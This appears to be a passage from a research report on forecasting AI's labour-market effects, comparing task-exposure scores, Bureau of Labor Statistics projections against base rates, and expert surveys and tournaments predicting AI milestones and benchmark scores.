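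Schmidt and colleagues also found that, among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew more where the exposure was concentrated in fewer tasks. One standard deviation more concentration went with 6 to 7 points more employment growth. If two occupations have ten tasks each, new machines might do 30 percent of every task in one, and three whole tasks but none of the other seven in the second. The average exposure is the same, but workers in the second occupation can spend their time on the seven remaining tasks. Scores that only average over tasks, such as Felten's and Eloundou's, don't measure this difference.

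The concentration result is less secure than the other, because it became much weaker when the researchers controlled for how manual or cognitive each occupation initially was. Neither effect is visible between 1880 and 1920, when census categories were changing and many other things affected employment.

The method has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. First, it compares employment growth in a decade with patents from the same decade, which a forecaster would not have at the start. Exposure changes slowly, so a forecaster could have used the previous decade's scores instead, and the effects kept growing for about 50 years. Second, even with patents from the same decade, the scores explained only about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth over ten years, so they are a poor guide to any one occupation even when the average effect is large.

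### What combining the measures adds

Frank and colleagues argued that employment is the wrong outcome to test, because people can lose their jobs even in a growing occupation. They used state unemployment office records from 2010 to 2020 to calculate the share of workers in each occupation group receiving unemployment benefits. Individual measures predicted this share poorly. Arntz and colleagues' scores did best, explaining 10.7 percent of the variation between occupations, states and months, while Frey and Osborne's explained 0.1 percent.

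Combining all the measures worked much better, explaining 29.8 percent of the variation. A baseline of education, skills, location and time of year explained 57.4 percent, and adding the measures raised this to 75.5 percent. Frank and colleagues concluded that the measures capture different aspects of exposure and that technology contributes to unemployment, but they did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

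Much of the improvement could have come simply from the exposure scores identifying which occupation group each record belonged to. The records cover fewer than two dozen broad groups, and the model had about a dozen scores to distinguish them. Almost any set of numbers that differs between construction workers and lawyers would help predict which group has more unemployment. Frank and colleagues also tested the model on records they had held back, but with so few groups, the model had almost certainly been trained on other records from the same group.

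In the full model, Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Eloundou's ratings both have negative weights, so more exposure goes with less unemployment, other things equal. Eloundou's ratings also concern language models that hardly anyone used before 2020. The combination therefore describes well which workers were claiming benefits, but nobody could have used it as a forecast in 2010.

### Three tests since ChatGPT

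The newer measures have been tested for only a few years, and the results seem to conflict. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, August 2025) used a household survey and found no sign of disruption. The economist Gad Levanon used an employer survey in 2026 and concluded that the measures did not work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP and found a large gap, but only among young workers.

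| | Household survey | Employer survey | Payroll records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Unemployment rate | Employment growth, adjusted for industry | Employment |
| Workers | All occupations | 29 white-collar groups | Full-time staff of ADP's clients |
| Period | 2022 to early 2025 | 2023 to 2025 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Main measure | Felten | Felten and Eloundou | Eloundou |
| Result | Up 0.30 points for the most exposed fifth, 0.94 for the least exposed | Correlation with growth of +0.28 (Felten) and +0.05 (Eloundou) | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, no comparable gap for experienced workers |

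The 19 percent is a relative figure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the most exposed occupations was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different outcomes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more young workers left. Statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at young workers separately and found unemployment rising among both exposed and unexposed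 workers, but unemployment rates by occupation detect a fall in hiring poorly.

Age matters because a study that pools all workers would find little effect. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. The age pattern is also new, since Schmidt and colleagues found in their historical data that average exposure had hurt older workers most.

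The choice of occupations explains some of the rest. Levanon compared white-collar jobs only with each other, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared them with manual and service jobs. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked only at occupations with many graduates, the difference between more and less exposed jobs was smaller. In their main regression, young workers' employment fell by 18 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halved this relative decline to 9 points. In a second sample, the same control reduced it from 19 points to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

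Neither estimate is clearly better. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. If something else has hurt young graduates, the estimate that leaves out education wrongly attributes that harm to AI. A 2026 review from Brookings lists other differences between exposed and unexposed jobs that could matter, including how much firms over-hired during the pandemic and how easily people can do the work from home.

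Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. Their main estimate changed little when they accounted for interest-rate sensitivity or remote work, or when they left out computer occupations. The most exposed jobs had boomed during the pandemic but were back to their earlier position by November 2022, so the later decline was more than a return to normal. The shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025, around the time of Eckhardt and Goldschlag's study, to 19 percent by June 2026.

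The most serious doubt is about the sample, because ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and its records over-represent exposed occupations. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. Both sources show a gap in the same direction, but the 19 percent is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

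Levanon's correlations are also uncertain because they cover only 29 groups. With a sample that small, a correlation of +0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.10 to +0.59. This range rules out a strong tendency for exposed white-collar jobs to shrink, but it does not show that they grew faster. Adjusting for industry would have removed any effect of AI that was equal across an industry's occupations.

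### Why exposed jobs need not disappear

An exposure score leaves out how customers respond when work becomes cheaper. Suppose AI lets each worker in an occupation produce 25 percent more, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls by 20 percent. If demand responds weakly to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by about 12 percent and firms need 11 percent fewer workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 40 percent and firms need 12 percent more workers. The exposure score is the same in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues found some historical evidence for this effect, since employment grew faster in industries with more relevant patents.

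Firms can also reassign people to tasks that machines don't do, so what people use AI for may be a better guide than how much of a job it could do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data on Claude conversations that separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not where they mostly asked for help. The distinction is promising, but the usage data come from 2025 and 2026, so it has yet to predict anything in advance.

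Adoption also takes time. About 9 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services when Eckhardt and Goldschlag wrote, and according to Brookings, fewer than a fifth were using it for any purpose in early 2026. It may therefore have been too early to test the newer measures against employment data, although this explanation will not hold indefinitely.

### Whether splitting jobs into tasks helped

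A fair test of task decomposition would keep the same judgements about what machines can do and change only whether the measure accounts for tasks. Comparing Arntz and colleagues' scores with Frey and Osborne's original probabilities comes close to this, because the scores are based on Frey and Osborne's labels. In Frank and colleagues' data, the scores predicted unemployment far better than the probabilities did, which is the strongest evidence for decomposition.

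But the measure's accuracy may not come from its use of tasks. Arntz and colleagues' regression also included workers' education, income and industry, which help predict unemployment regardless of what machines can do. Much of the period was also over before they published. Their best example of Frey and Osborne overstating the risk was bookkeeping clerks, but later data weaken it. According to Levanon, employment in that occupation grew from 2015 to 2019 but shrank from 2023 to 2025, relative to the industries where the clerks work.

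Employment of customer service representatives reversed even more sharply, from growth of 3.2 percent a year to a decline of 4.2 percent, and employment of wholesale sales representatives also fell. Levanon cannot separate AI from other causes of these declines, such as offshoring. Still, most of these jobs are in the clerical and sales work that the routine-task categories had marked as vulnerable in 2003. Task data have therefore been useful, but mainly as simple categories, and there is little evidence that the more detailed scores predict employment any better.

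Levanon thinks the old categories are no longer enough, because graphic designers and translators have also lost jobs, although their work is skilled and not routine in the usual sense. He proposes asking how completely someone could specify and check a job's output. This measure fits the recent declines, but he arrived at it after seeing them, and he admits that he also explained after the fact why secretaries have done better than other clerical workers. He has made testable predictions too. He expects employment of claims adjusters, cost estimators, and compensation and benefits specialists, which was still growing or roughly flat, to start falling within two to three years.

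## Official job projections and base rates

Official projections give a number of jobs for a stated year, whereas exposure scores rank occupations and seldom give such a number. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its first formal numerical projections in 1960, according to *Summary Brief National Employment Projections* (2020), and now projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. It assumes that technology will keep changing jobs at roughly its past pace, so its record is a test of how well base rates of occupational change work.

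### From population to occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts by projecting the supply of workers. It takes the Census Bureau's projected population for each group, defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and multiplies it by the share of that group it expects to be working or looking for work. It then uses a model of the whole economy to project total output in the final year. The model assumes full employment, so the projections don't account for recessions and booms.

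Next, the Bureau divides output among industries. It uses an input–output table, which shows what industries buy from each other, so a projected rise in demand for cars also raises projected steel output. The Bureau then calculates each industry's employment from its output and the labour needed per unit.

The last step turns industries into occupations. A table called the National Employment Matrix gives the share of each industry's workers who belong to each occupation, known as the industry's staffing pattern. In 2019, for instance, flight attendants made up 25.8 percent of workers in scheduled air transport, according to Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*. The projection for an occupation is a sum over all industries:

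jobs in occupation = Σ (jobs in industry × occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

Atalay illustrates this with an economy in which manufacturing has half of all jobs and half of manufacturing workers are in production. If manufacturing shrinks to 20 percent of jobs and its staffing pattern stays the same, production workers fall from 25 to 10 percent of the workforce. If machines also cut production workers' share of manufacturing jobs from 50 to 40 percent, production workers fall to 8 percent of the workforce.

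Every step of the projections uses past rates of change in labour force participation, productivity or staffing patterns. Analysts then research new technologies and adjust the results. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the Bureau makes these adjustments "conservatively, where there is convincing evidence for a change".

### The occupations that automation writers named

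Widely cited works on robots and AI have used 27 occupations as examples of jobs at risk. The Bureau's figures show how employment in these occupations changed in the decade before the recent advances in AI and in the decade when those advances began. The table gives some of these figures. The first column covers employees only, while the others include the self-employed.

| Occupation | Actual, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 | Projected, 2019–29 |
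|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 0% | +13% | +9% | +2% |
| Fast-food and counter workers | +35% | +14% | +30% | +11% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% | +20% |
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% | +4% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% | −2% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −36% | +8% | −21% | −3% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% | −9% |
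| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% | −14% |
| All occupations | +10% | +10% | +7% | +4% |

Earlier computers had little effect on ten of the 27 occupations, including truck drivers and fast-food workers, so these ten are the best test of the claim that AI and robots were a new threat. Their combined employment grew by 13.9 percent from 2008 to 2018, twice as fast as employment overall. Older software and the internet had already affected the other 17, including telemarketers and cashiers, and employment in those occupations grew by only 2.7 percent.

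Radiologists were another popular example. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that the outlook for their jobs over the next five to ten years was quite negative. The number of American radiologists treating patients grew from about 28,400 in 2000 to 37,100 in 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts radiologists differently, expects modest growth from 2024 to 2034.

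The Bureau projected 7.8 percent growth for the 27 occupations as a whole, close to the actual 7.5 percent. This was partly luck, because it underestimated growth in the first group by five percentage points and overestimated it in the second by four. For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the projected growth rate was off by an average of 15 percentage points, and the Bureau got the direction right for 16.

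The projection for telemarketers was one of the worst misses. The Bureau expected a small decline, but their number halved. The Bureau attributed most of the losses to "do not call" registries and caller ID, not to automation. According to Atalay, the Bureau was even further off in 2010, when it projected 7 percent growth over a decade in which the occupation again lost almost half its jobs.

A forecaster who had repeated each occupation's growth from 1999 to 2009 would have been wrong by 19 points on average, but a few occupations that had boomed, such as interpreters, dominate that average. The repeated trend was closer than the Bureau's projection for half of the 26 occupations, and its median error was slightly smaller, at 11 points against 13. The comparison gives the trend a slight advantage, because a forecaster in 2008 would not have had data for 2009.

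Programmers, telemarketers, journalists and ticket agents each lost about a fifth or more of their jobs in the first decade and again in the next. The Bureau projected small declines or growth, so extending the earlier trend gave a more accurate forecast for all four. Interpreters, financial advisors, loan officers and paralegals had grown by 40 percent or more in the first decade, and the Bureau's projections were more accurate for them because it expected growth to slow. In this small sample, steep declines persisted more than rapid growth did.

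The projections to 2029 are already partly testable. The Bureau expected 2.06 million heavy-truck drivers in 2029, but there were already 2.19 million by 2022. It expected customer service representatives to decline by 2 percent over the decade, but they had declined by 7 percent by 2024. It expected 20 percent more interpreters and translators, but there were 3 percent fewer. The Bureau now says that AI translation has reduced demand for them, so their long record of growth may have stopped being a good guide.

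### How rare large declines are

Many readers took Frey and Osborne to predict that 47 percent of jobs would disappear over 20 years, which would require employment to shrink by about 27 percent per decade. From 1999 to 2018, 15 percent of individual occupations shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, but they accounted for only 9 percent of jobs in 1999.

Occupations that shrank by more than 45 percent over those 19 years lost 4.4 million jobs in total, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. Data entry keyers, typists, file clerks and sewing machine operators were among the largest of these occupations. Computers and mechanical equipment that had existed for decades probably eliminated more of these jobs than AI did, and so did foreign competition. Total employment grew by 17 percent over the same period.

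Based on these figures, a forecaster who knows nothing else about an occupation can start with a probability of about 15 percent that it will shrink by a quarter in a decade, or lower if the occupation is large. A claim that half of all occupations will shrink that much needs strong evidence that this technology differs from earlier ones.

### The Bureau's record against simple rules

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) evaluates its ten-year employment projections after the period ends. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* covers 2014 to 2024, and earlier evaluations cover 2012 to 2022 (BLS) and 2008 to 2018 (BLS). BLS compares the projections with a baseline that assumes each occupation keeps the same share of total employment. The error is the gap between the projected and actual shares, summed over all detailed occupations.

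| Period | BLS error | Baseline error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 14.7 points | 15.8 points | 7% |
| 2012–22 | 17.1 points | 17.8 points | 4% |
| 2014–24 | 19.6 points | 21.1 points | 7% |

The baseline assumes no change in shares, so its error equals the actual change in the mix of occupations. The Bureau's elaborate method therefore anticipated only a small part of that change. Half of the projection's error is the share of workers it put in the wrong occupation, which was about 10 percent for 2014–24. The Bureau does better with the 22 major occupational groups, where its error was 17 percent lower than the baseline's in the latest evaluation.

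For 2014–24, the Bureau correctly projected whether 19 of the 22 major occupational groups would grow or shrink (86 percent). That is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group, which would have been right for the 18 that grew (82 percent). Predicting which occupations will grow faster than the economy is harder. The Bureau was right 52 percent of the time for 2008–18, barely better than a coin toss, and its evaluations of two other periods give 57 percent (BLS) and 58 percent (BLS).

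Atalay's results are more favourable. Across about 100 broader occupations, the Bureau's projections explained 25.6 percent of the variation in growth from 2010 to 2019, and an earlier set explained 16.3 percent for 2000 to 2010. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 18.5 percent for the 2010s, or 33.9 percent when combined with the Bureau's projections. This suggests that the Bureau could have improved its projections by giving more weight to automation, but Atalay fitted the combination to the same decade it was meant to predict. A measure of routine tasks might have helped just as much, since its correlation with Frey and Osborne's probabilities was 0.79.

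Critics often say that the Bureau projects too little change. Veneri (1997) found that the occupational projections for 1995 were too conservative, although they correctly predicted the direction of change for all nine major groups. In *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, Heppner (2025) reports that the Bureau has historically underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. In the most extreme example, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent, while the Bureau had projected 23 percent.

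Good forecasts should vary less than outcomes, because much of what happens is unpredictable. If the Bureau's projected differences between occupations were too small, occupations it expected to grow 10 points faster than others would have grown more than 10 points faster on average. In Atalay's regressions, they grew 10.8 points faster in the 2010s and 9.4 points faster in the 2000s. By this test, the projected differences were about the right size, even though actual growth varied roughly twice as much as projected growth. Projecting larger differences would have improved accuracy only if the Bureau had known which occupations would depart further from the average.

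The Bureau compares its industry projections with a forecast that extends the past trend. In *Evaluating the 1996–2006 employment projections*, Wyatt (2010) found that the Bureau's projections had an average error of 24.7 percent per industry, against 26.7 percent for a forecast that repeated the previous decade's growth rate. The Bureau predicted the direction of change correctly for 72 percent of industries, compared with 68 percent for the trend forecast.

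The Bureau did much better against the trend in the latest comparison, but most of its advantage came from ignoring the business cycle rather than from understanding technology. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* puts the error for total employment in 2024 at 6 percent for the Bureau and 13 percent for the trend. BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that the trend is a straight line fitted to the previous ten years, which in this case included the housing crash and the Great Recession. The line showed construction employment falling to 3.5 million by 2024, but the actual figure was 8.2 million. The Bureau assumed full employment, so it did not project the slump forward.

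### Two earlier automation scares

Americans also worried about automation in the early 1960s, when the RAND panel expected it to displace a quarter of the workforce. The government set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which concluded in 1966 that technical progress had sped up but that a sharp break was unlikely in the following decade, and that unemployment depended mainly on demand in the economy. This was essentially a base-rate forecast, and it was right. Unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in the late 1960s, and employment grew by about a fifth over ten years. Unemployment rose steeply in the mid-1970s, but during a recession in which productivity growth was slowing, whereas an automation boom would have sped it up.

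In the mid-1980s, the economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin modelled the effects of office and factory automation up to 2000. They used an input–output model, as the Bureau does, but replaced the historical pace of change with explicit assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt computers and robots. In the scenario with the fastest adoption, producing the goods of 2000 took about 20 million fewer workers than it would have with 1980 technology. This figure compares two hypothetical economies and does not forecast unemployment, so the large rise in employment by 2000 does not refute it.

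Leontief and Duchin's forecast about office work is easier to check. In their fast scenario, clerical workers fall from about 18 percent of the workforce in 1978 to less than 12 percent in 2000. According to the Bureau, office and administrative workers made up 11 percent of employment in 2024, after a considerable decline since 2000. The comparison is rough because the categories have changed, and the modern one leaves out cashiers. Still, Leontief and Duchin seem to have correctly predicted that clerical workers' share of employment would fall, but to have expected it about 25 years too soon.

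### When the past rate stops applying

Occupations usually change slowly because their tasks are varied, adoption is slow and demand grows. Exposed jobs often survive for the same reasons. Employers also often reduce staff by not replacing people who leave. These reasons would have applied to most technologies of the past century, and they explain why the 1966 commission did better than the RAND panel.

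But a forecast based on past rates cannot predict when the rate will change. Saunders (1992), in *BLS employment projections for 1990*, concluded that the Bureau often failed to foresee major structural shifts. Wyatt's evaluation contains examples. The share of women in the labour force had risen from 55.3 percent in 1986 to 59.3 percent in 1996, and the Bureau expected it to reach 61.4 percent in 2006. It peaked at 60 percent in 1999 and then declined. The Bureau also expected clothing manufacturers to lose 26 percent of their jobs over the decade, in line with the industry's long decline. They lost 71 percent while imports grew rapidly.

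A test of the Bureau's method on the years up to 2018 therefore provides little evidence about AI that can do many kinds of cognitive work, because no such technology existed in those years. The method's accuracy in that period shows that slow change is the right starting assumption. How far to depart from that assumption depends on evidence about the new technology.

A single projected number also leaves out the possibility of a sudden change. Suppose a forecaster sees an 80 percent chance that change stays slow and an occupation shrinks by 4 percent, and a 20 percent chance that change speeds up and the occupation shrinks by 40 percent. The expected decline is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 40, or about 11 percent. A 4 percent decline would still be the most likely outcome, but that number alone would be a poor guide for someone deciding whether to train for the job. The Bureau publishes no probabilities,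 so nobody can calculate a Brier score for its projections.

### AI in the current projections

In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and it acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change. It has still lowered its expectations for some occupations. It projects that employment will fall 5.5 percent for customer service representatives and 5.1 percent for claims adjusters, and will barely grow for paralegals. It expects AI to make medical secretaries more productive too, but projects that their employment will grow 4.2 percent because demand for healthcare is growing.

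The Bureau's projections for the 24 occupations it discusses as affected by AI add up to a 0.8 percent decline in jobs over ten years, compared with growth of 3.1 percent for all jobs. This is a small effect for a technology that can already do much of the work in some of these occupations.

BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026), updated in August 2026, projects that total employment will grow by 3.5 percent from 2025 to 2035 and that office and administrative support will shrink by 4 percent, almost the same as projected a year earlier. Projected growth in computer and mathematical occupations fell from 10.1 to 7.3 percent. The Bureau also expects AI to create work, including 120,400 jobs in data processing, web hosting and related services. The update also introduced categories of AI exposure, but the Bureau warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that these are not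 employment forecasts.

Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) contrasts the projections with talk of an "AI job apocalypse" and finds them more nuanced. However, the projections are weak evidence against a collapse in jobs, because the Bureau assumed that technology would change at its historical pace. The Bureau acknowledges in its AI factsheet that recent developments could make technological progress faster than in the past.

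The Bureau projects that even the occupations it expects to shrink fastest will decline more slowly than they have in the past. The table compares projections reported by TechInformed with the average rate of decline from 1999 to 2018.

| Occupation | Average decline per decade, 1999–2018 | Projected decline by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 70% | 28% |
| Word processors and typists | 58% | 34% |
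| Switchboard operators | 48% | 26% |
| Data entry keyers | 44% | 26% |

The workers who remain may do the parts of the job that are hardest to automate, which would justify expecting a slower decline. But in 2008 the Bureau also projected slower declines for programmers and telemarketers, and their jobs kept disappearing at least as fast as before.

Early data suggest that employment in AI-exposed jobs is falling behind total employment somewhat faster than projected. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The decline would have been larger without medical secretaries, a fast-growing occupation. The Bureau's projections for its 24 occupations imply an average gap of about 0.4 percentage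 points a year, compared with the one-point gap in this data. However, the two lists of occupations differ, and a single year could easily be unrepresentative. The employment survey also pools three years of responses, so a sudden change in hiring would take time to show up fully.

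## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress

Whether AI will change jobs faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes depends first on what AI becomes able to do. Since 2016, researchers have run several surveys and tournaments to forecast AI's abilities. Most covered only the next one to four years, but the best-known survey is now ten years old.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted in May and June 2016, 352 (21 percent) replied. The most useful questions for scoring forecasts concern 32 milestones, many of them described precisely enough to check. Folding laundry, for example, means folding it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The forecast date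 for each milestone comes from a random group of only 24 to 52 respondents.

Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a stated number of years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

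The two forms are logically equivalent but produced different answers. When asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, respondents who named years gave horizons about 29 percent shorter than those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

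Another change of wording had a much larger effect. The average forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but a 50 percent chance that they would do so at every occupation within 122 years. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. Forecasts also varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citations made no detectable difference.

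### Ten milestones after ten years

The table scores ten of the milestones. The writer Scott Alexander assessed the whole list in 2023, with the help of judges, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The table uses those verdicts for poker, factual questions, transcription, Python and essays. The last column applies the Tauri Group's success window of 30 percent of the horizon on either side.

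| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened | Correctly timed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by 2023 | No, AI was slower |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | Yes |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not by 2025 | No, AI was slower |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Near miss in 2019 | No |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 2023 | 2022 | Yes |
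| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2024 | 2022 | Yes |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2021 | No, AI was faster |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | Yes, barely |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | No, AI was faster |
| Routinely prove publishable new theorems | 2059 | 2026 | No, AI was faster |

Four out of ten is close to the 35 percent that Mullins found for older long-range forecasts, but these ten are selected milestones with fairly clear outcomes, so the rate means little. The pattern of errors is more informative. The researchers expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best students in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. By 2025, robots could fold clothes, but more slowly than shop staff. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that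 its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, in which the best human score was 90.

The milestone for mathematical research was the researchers' largest error. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematics papers, which Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). They include a slightly faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, one of the most widely used procedures in computing. The milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems itself, and many of the new results solve problems that people had posed, so a strict judge could withhold full credit. But for the proofs, the forecast was still about 33 years too late.

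Whether and when two of the milestones were reached depends on interpretation. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of StarCraft II players, but DeepMind never showed that it could beat the best players half the time. The StarCraft forecast was wrong either way. If AlphaStar's result counts, it came before the forecast window opened, and if it doesn't, the window closed in 2024 without the milestone being reached. If ChatGPT reached the essay milestone on its release in November 2022, it did so a couple of months before that forecast's window opened, but if it took until the following spring, the forecast was correct.

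### Why the survey looked better in 2023

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". Six milestones came earlier than expected and six later, and only the Angry Birds milestone fell outside the respondents' 90 percent range. Alexander was especially impressed that the respondents had predicted AI would write school essays in 2023.

That success depends on how the question was worded. Alexander's dates apparently come from the respondents who named years, whose median for essays was 2023. Grace and colleagues' combined estimate was 9.6 years, which gives 2026. The same survey therefore gives a forecast that was either exactly right or three years late.

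The forecasters also looked more accurate because the assessment took place in 2023. Nobody could yet call the mathematics forecasts wrong, because their target dates were decades away and AI had not reached the milestones. The largest errors became clear only in 2025 and 2026, and in each case AI reached the milestone earlier than forecast.

A repeat of the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and 740 respondents, was much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new respondents expected and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90 percent ranges. Some had already happened when the respondents answered. For instance, the poker program Pluribus had beaten professional players in 2019, but the median answer put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and, according to the judges,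 reached five more milestones that the respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of calculating a date. He cites Platt's law, a joke that advanced AI is always about 30 years away. Surveys held six years apart should give dates six years apart if respondents always name the same number of years, and the same date if they have a fixed date in mind. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. Another survey in late 2019 had suggested some real updating. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly contacted researchers held views about advanced AI similar to those of 2016, but expected several near-term milestones sooner.

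The 2022 respondents also made some large and justified revisions. They moved their forecast for the Putnam milestone from 2051 to 2027, within two years of the actual date, and their forecast for mathematical research from 2066 to 2037. But across all the milestones, the order they expected had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

### Contests on benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing AI, such as the competition mathematics problems in MATH or the exam questions in MMLU, which cover dozens of subjects. Scores have dates and definite values, which prevents most arguments about whether AI has reached a milestone.

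In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted benchmark scores. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. A Google model scored about 50 percent. Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the following year. The results fell close to the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

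The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, asked a wider range of questions. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the two numbers. The experts came from several fields, and few specialised in AI. Only five to nine AI specialists answered some of the main questions about advanced AI.

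Participants worked first alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped others improve theirs. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Question wording affected the answers here too. Hadshar notes that after the tournament, about 26 percent of superforecasters gave at least even odds to artificial general intelligence by 2070, but about 38 percent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The two extra years cannot plausibly explain that difference.

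The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
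| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the Olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored. The benchmark probabilities are harder to judge because forecasters had to divide 100 percent among many possible scores. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

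Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Experts gave higher probabilities to AI progress than superforecasters did and were more accurate, but this may be because they expect more from technology in general, not because they understood the field better. They also expected more progress in climate technology, where they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected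 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants failed to beat either a "no change" rule or an extrapolated trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat "no change", but not that they beat the trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple rules predict well.

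### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did better in a survey of forecasts for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Its 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

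| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
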